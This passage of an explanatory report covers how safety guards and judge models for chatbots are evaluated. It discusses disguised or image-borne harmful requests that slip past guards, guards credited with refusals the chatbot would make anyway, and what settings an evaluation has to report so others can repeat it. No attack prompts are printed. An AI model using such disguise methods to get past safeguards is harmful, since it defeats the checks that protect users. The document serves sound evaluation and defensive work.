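|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the attacker disguised it | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

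A deployed guard receives only the disguised request the attacker sends, but an evaluator can accidentally give it the original. Zhang and colleagues found that the reference implementation they examined has a single field for the prompt, so it can't distinguish the two. Someone who ported that code faithfully would copy the error. They found similar structures in other released code, but their own experiment is the only case they can point to where this weakness inflated a result.

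The split can also reveal differences that don't show in the total. In another test, systems with two different guards refused 100 and 91 of 100 requests. The first guard made 99 of its system's 100 refusals, while the second made none because it couldn't read images.

A guard's share of the refusals can still overstate its benefit, because the guard acts first and its share includes requests that the chatbot would have refused on its own. To measure the benefit, the evaluator also has to run the chatbot without the guard. Zhang and colleagues did this and compared the results on the same prompts with McNemar's test. WildGuard appeared to cut the attack success rate by 38 to 59 points when it could read the original requests. The cut was 9 to 20 points when it read what the attacker had sent, and in one of the four conditions it could have been due to chance.

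## What an evaluation should report so that others can repeat it

Many published comparisons of detectors are hard to interpret because a paper left out a setting, such as a parsing rule or the wording of a policy. Machine translation researchers had the same problem with BLEU, their standard metric, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a human translation. One of them wrote a tool that prints its settings to address this.

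### SacreBLEU's signature

Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one system's translations in 12 language directions after preparing the text in several common ways, such as splitting off punctuation or breaking up compound words. The choice changed the score by about 1 point on average and by 1.8 points for German to English, which is more than the improvement many papers claimed. Post also checked seven influential papers, and four of them didn't make clear which preparation they had used. The name of a test set could also be ambiguous. The 2014 English–German set has one version with 2,737 sentences and another with 3,004.

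Post's tool, SacreBLEU, removes some of these choices. It downloads the human translations and prepares them itself, so users can't accidentally alter them. It then prints a short signature that records the settings. One of Post's examples begins:

```
BLEU+c.mixed+l.en-de+#.1+s.exp+t.wmt14
```

This means that the score distinguishes upper and lower case, the direction is English to German, each sentence has one human translation, and the program used exponential smoothing (a way of handling word sequences with no matches). The field "wmt14" shows that the author used the shorter version of the test set, because the longer one is called "wmt14/full". Two more fields give the rule for splitting text into words and the version of SacreBLEU.

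Researchers were slow to adopt SacreBLEU, even though it is free and its signature fits in a footnote. For *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. Nearly all of them used BLEU. Use of SacreBLEU was growing, but it was still far from widely adopted in 2020. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their systems with scores copied from earlier work, and some of these papers didn't use SacreBLEU. The survey counted a paper as using SacreBLEU whether or not it printed the signature, so papers with the full signature may have been even rarer.

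A safety detector is harder to describe in one line than BLEU, which has a handful of settings with a few common values each. A detector's template and policy can contain any text, so a signature can only include a hash of them, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Matching hashes show that two teams used the same text. If the hashes differ, the cause could be an extra space or a missing list of categories, and readers need the full text to find out. A shared tool also can't impose one standard preparation the way SacreBLEU does, because each guard expects its own template.

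### The fields a detector needs

Most of the fields below would have exposed a problem described earlier.

| Field | What to report | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Official release, wrapper or port, with its version | A port that measures something else, as StrongREJECT's documented formula would |
| Weights | Repository, revision and number format | A model that changed without a new name |
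| Template | Full text, or a hash and a link, and whether anyone adapted it | Llama Guard 2's faulty template |
| Policy | Categories and their descriptions | A guard penalised for ignoring profanity that its policy allows |
| Texts | Dataset revision, which messages the detector read, and how many it read only in part | A guard that read the request before the attacker disguised it |
| Decoding | Sampling, token limit and batch size | Verdicts that change from run to run |
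| Software | Library versions and hardware | A changed default or a padding fault |
| Parser | The rule that turns output into a label | Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, worth 37 points of recall |
| Unreadable outputs | Their number and treatment | An F1 that could be 0.78 or 0.88 |
| Threshold | Its value, the score it applies to and how the team chose it | A threshold tuned for only one of two guards |
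| Date | When the detector scored the texts | Silent retraining, as with Perspective |
| Conformance | Agreement with the official release, and on which texts | A port that differs from the original |
| Human check | Error rates against human labels, and on which texts | A faithful copy of an inaccurate judge |

Some fields matter more on certain routes. Users of a hosted service often can't name the revision of the weights, so the date is the best substitute, although it doesn't identify the model that was running that day. An official release run with its default settings doesn't need a conformance test. A report on a wrapper needs to show how much of the prompt changed, because the label "adapted" doesn't.

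An evaluation should report the detector's threshold and how the team chose it. A threshold of 0.3 could be the authors' default, the value that flags 5% of harmless validation texts, or the value that gave the best F1 on the test set. In the last case, the F1 overstates how well the detector would do on new texts, and a reader who sees only "0.3" can't tell.

### A complete record

In the first section's example, a team used a port of a published judge to test a new chatbot, model D, and reported an attack success rate of 13%. Its full record might look like this, with every name, hash and result invented:

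| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector and role | ExampleGuard 8B, judging whether responses comply with harmful requests |
| Route | Port for Inspect, task version 2-B, commit 4c1d92 |
| Weights | Authors' repository, revision 9e07c1, 16-bit |
| Template | Adapted to ask for a one-word answer; full text in the appendix; hash 71ac0d |
| Policy | Authors' 12 categories, version 1.1, with descriptions |
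| Texts | The published study's 200 requests, in English, with D's replies; 3 replies cut at 4,096 tokens |
| Decoding | Sampling off, limit of 20 tokens, one text at a time |
| Software | vLLM 0.10.2, transformers 4.57.6; all other versions in a published file; one L40 graphics card |
| Parser | First word of the output, ignoring case; anything except "safe" or "unsafe" is unreadable |
| Unreadable outputs | 7 of 200, left out of the rate |
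| Threshold | None set; the more probable word wins |
| Date | 3 November 2026 |
| Conformance | Failed. On 600 stored responses from models A, B and C, the port agreed with the packaged judge on 560 (kappa 0.76), and A's rate was 24% instead of 30%. The limits, set in advance, were a kappa of 0.90 and two points |
| Human check | None for model D |
| Result | 25 flagged, 168 passed: 13.0% (95% interval 9% to 18%) |
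| Released data | Request numbers, raw outputs and labels; responses on application |

Because the conformance test failed, readers should compare D's 13% only with the port's own rates for B (11%) and C (9%), not with the published figures. But the standard error of the difference between B and D is about 3.3 points, so the two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The counts also let readers apply their own rule to the seven unreadable outputs. D's rate would be 12.5% if all seven were safe and 16% if all were harmful.

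The team could put a signature under its results table and the full record in an appendix:

```
ExampleGuard-8B|port:2-B|rev:9e07c1|tmpl:adapted-71ac0d|policy:1.1|
dec:greedy-20|parse:first-word|unread:drop-7|date:2026-11-03|conf:0.76
```

### What existing tools record

Most published results omit even basic settings. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 200,000 AI evaluation results in 31 formats and converted them to a common one. With each format weighted equally, only 23% of results included the temperature. Across all results, 98% omitted the service or software that ran the model or marked it as unknown.

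JudgeArena, the library for comparing chatbots' answers, keeps one of the fullest records. Lushtaku and colleagues say each run saves the command, every setting including the defaults, the start and end times, the library versions, the JudgeArena commit and hashes of the judge's prompts. Their sample record covers 30 comparisons between two models, with 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties, 2 missing verdicts and a win rate of 0.143. Readers can infer that the program counted each tie as half a win and left out the missing verdicts, because (3 + 1) / 28 = 0.143. Counting the missing verdicts as losses would have given 0.133.

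This metadata does not seem sufficient to reconstruct every evaluation fully, although Lushtaku and colleagues consider it so. Neither the sample record nor their list of fields includes a revision for the judge's weights. The hashes cover the grading prompt but apparently not the chat template stored with the model. If someone edited that template, as happened with Llama Guard 2, the records from before and after the edit could match.

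Official benchmark code often records less than shared libraries do. In the same paper's comparison of six tools, the three that combine benchmarks log such metadata, but the three from a single benchmark's developers don't.

Inspect's logs cover individual texts most thoroughly. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, each log stores every sample's input, output and score. If someone later corrects a score, the log keeps the old value and can record who changed it and why. But by default, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. An evaluator who uses a hosted judge should consider saving them for every call, because raw responses often include the name of the model that produced them.

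Inspect Evals recommends that an evaluation's code pin each dataset to an exact commit, store the prompt version with the results and give every sample a stable identifier. Its checklist also requires contributors to credit any code they copied or adapted, which helps readers see which parts of a port came from the official release. These rules are sensible for any port, although the project no longer accepts code for new evaluations.

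Mozilla.ai's benchmark tables include several of the fields needed to repeat an evaluation but leave some blank. The table on any-guardrail's *Llama Guard* page lists an F1 of 0.84 on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The dataset's revision is "unspecified", the threshold is "native-valid" (presumably the wrapper's own verdict), and a column that seems to be for overlap with the training data is empty. The page covers both the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, but the table doesn't show which one got the score or how many outputs were unreadable.

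Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for whatever replaces Perspective. Five concern governance, such as independence from vendors and funding that doesn't depend on one sponsor, and an evaluator can't meet those by reporting more. The technical requirement closest to the list above is reproducibility, which requires the model, dataset and metric behind every evaluation, and a pinned version that others can cite. Two other technical requirements would add useful information to most records. One is a statement of what the detector measures and where that stops applying, and the other is separate results for each language. Hartmann and colleagues find no available classifier that meets the requirements for both reproducibility and a clearly stated scope. They also object that people version the policy prompts of open guards no more carefully than companies versioned their models.

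### What official guidance asks for

Governments have begun to publish advice on evaluation, though mostly for tests of what models can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from nine countries and the European Union for third-party evaluators. It advises them to keep logs from both the judge and the tested model, and to record the model version, provider, code commit, prompt templates and scoring configuration. It also advises them to check the judge against human labels on a representative sample, and to use the same grader and scoring criteria for every model they compare.

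The guidance also warns that a misconfigured chat template or compressed weights can make a model perform worse without obvious signs. It recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. The same check would work well for guards, and it's how Hoover and colleagues noticed their problem with NemoGuard.

But the document excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming from its scope, including automated forms such as refusal tests. A study that reports attack success rates therefore falls outside it, though the study could still follow the advice on judges, which doesn't depend on the subject of the test.

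In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a draft on the same kind of evaluation, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary, and one of its three main sections covers analysing and reporting results.

An appendix to the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility and internal and external validity, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. If a developer uses a judge in such an evaluation, the requirement presumably extends to the judge's verdicts, since the result depends on them.

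### How much is enough

People disagree about whether a list of settings can ever be enough to identify an evaluation. A one-line signature listing the settings takes almost no effort, and authors are more likely to print one than to maintain an archive. Batzner and colleagues decided against a single fingerprint for their database because they don't want to assume that any fixed set of settings is enough. They give each run a random identifier and store whatever context is available, which keeps repeated and conflicting runs visible.

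Their own tests support that decision. They reran three models on 14 of HELM's benchmarks and compared the scores on each text with HELM's published records. On one benchmark, the official and local runs followed the same recipe but used different examples, because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows. On another, some official completions were empty and had scored zero, while the local ones contained text. In both cases, a signature made from the recipe would have been the same for the official and local runs. A hash of the row numbers would also have missed the changed examples, so a record should include a hash of the texts themselves.

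A headline score can be badly misleading even when every setting is known. Marie and colleagues took a system's Japanese–English translations and replaced one sentence with a single token repeated 10,000 times, which lowered the BLEU score from 25.5 to 18.7. SacreBLEU would print the same signature for both files, but anyone who opened the second file would soon find the problem.

Authors who share a container don't have to list every setting. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, so another team can run the same software on a different computer. This is the most convenient option for a team that wants to grade a new chatbot with an old detector, but it also preserves mistakes, including ones the authors never noticed. A container doesn't keep the hardware the same, and it can't include a judge model that runs on a provider's servers.

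The third option is to store the texts and the detector's verdict on each one. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluations should publish such data in a shared format, because total scores don't show which items produced them. Translation researchers already benefit from this. The sacreBLEU page on GitHub explains how to download and rescore translations that competing systems submitted to an annual contest. Marie and colleagues rescored submissions from the 2020 contest with a second metric, chrF, without having to run the systems. For Japanese to English, the system that led by 1.1 BLEU points came second by a tiny margin on chrF.

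The right choice depends on what later researchers want to do:

| Later task | Signature | Container | Stored texts and verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether two papers used the same settings | Yes, for the settings it lists | Yes | No |
| Grade a new chatbot with the old detector | Only after rebuilding the setup | Yes | No |
| Grade the old responses with a better detector | No | Only if it includes the responses | Yes |
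| Test whether a gap between two detectors is chance | No | Only after running both on the texts | Yes, if both graded the same texts |

The stored texts and verdicts are probably the most useful things to release from a study that uses a judge, because they let a later team correct a parser, change a threshold or replace the judge. A working copy of the detector is more useful when the study introduces one. Both kinds of study can also include a full written record, since it takes little work to produce.

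### Costs, licences and harmful text

Storage is rarely the main obstacle. Inspect's logs can reach several gigabytes, but mostly for long agent tasks. A few hundred chatbot responses take up very little space. Not storing the data can be much more expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the evaluations in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting repeated runs, failed attempts or tests of AI agents.

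Including a detector's weights in a container makes it large and means redistributing the model. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter guard take about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Meta distributes Llama Guard under its own licence and requires users to request access, so a team should check the terms before publishing a container that includes the weights. The team could instead publish a container that downloads a pinned revision, but the download would fail if Meta removed the repository.

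Harmful text is harder to publish responsibly, because a successful attack on a chatbot may produce usable instructions for making a weapon. The responses that matter most for checking a judge are often the riskiest to publish. Publishing the attack prompts would also help people reuse them, and developers could train on them, deliberately or not, which would make the test less useful for later models.

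One partial remedy is to release identifiers and scores without the texts, as Hartmann and colleagues did for Perspective. This worked for them because other people had already published most of the texts. A chatbot's responses usually exist only in the evaluator's files, so outsiders can't look them up by identifier. They can still recalculate the rates under another rule for unreadable outputs, or run McNemar's test on two detectors' verdicts, but they can't grade the responses again or see why the detectors disagreed.

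A team needs people to review the responses before release, because its detector can misjudge which ones are harmful. In the first section's example, the detector flagged 60 of 200 responses, including 20 that were harmless, and missed 10 harmful ones. If the team published only the responses that the detector passed, the public file would include those 10 harmful responses and omit the 20 harmless ones. The team could instead publish the responses that reviewers consider harmless and give vetted researchers access to the rest. If it also publishes a hash of every withheld response, those researchers can confirm that they received the same texts that the detector graded.
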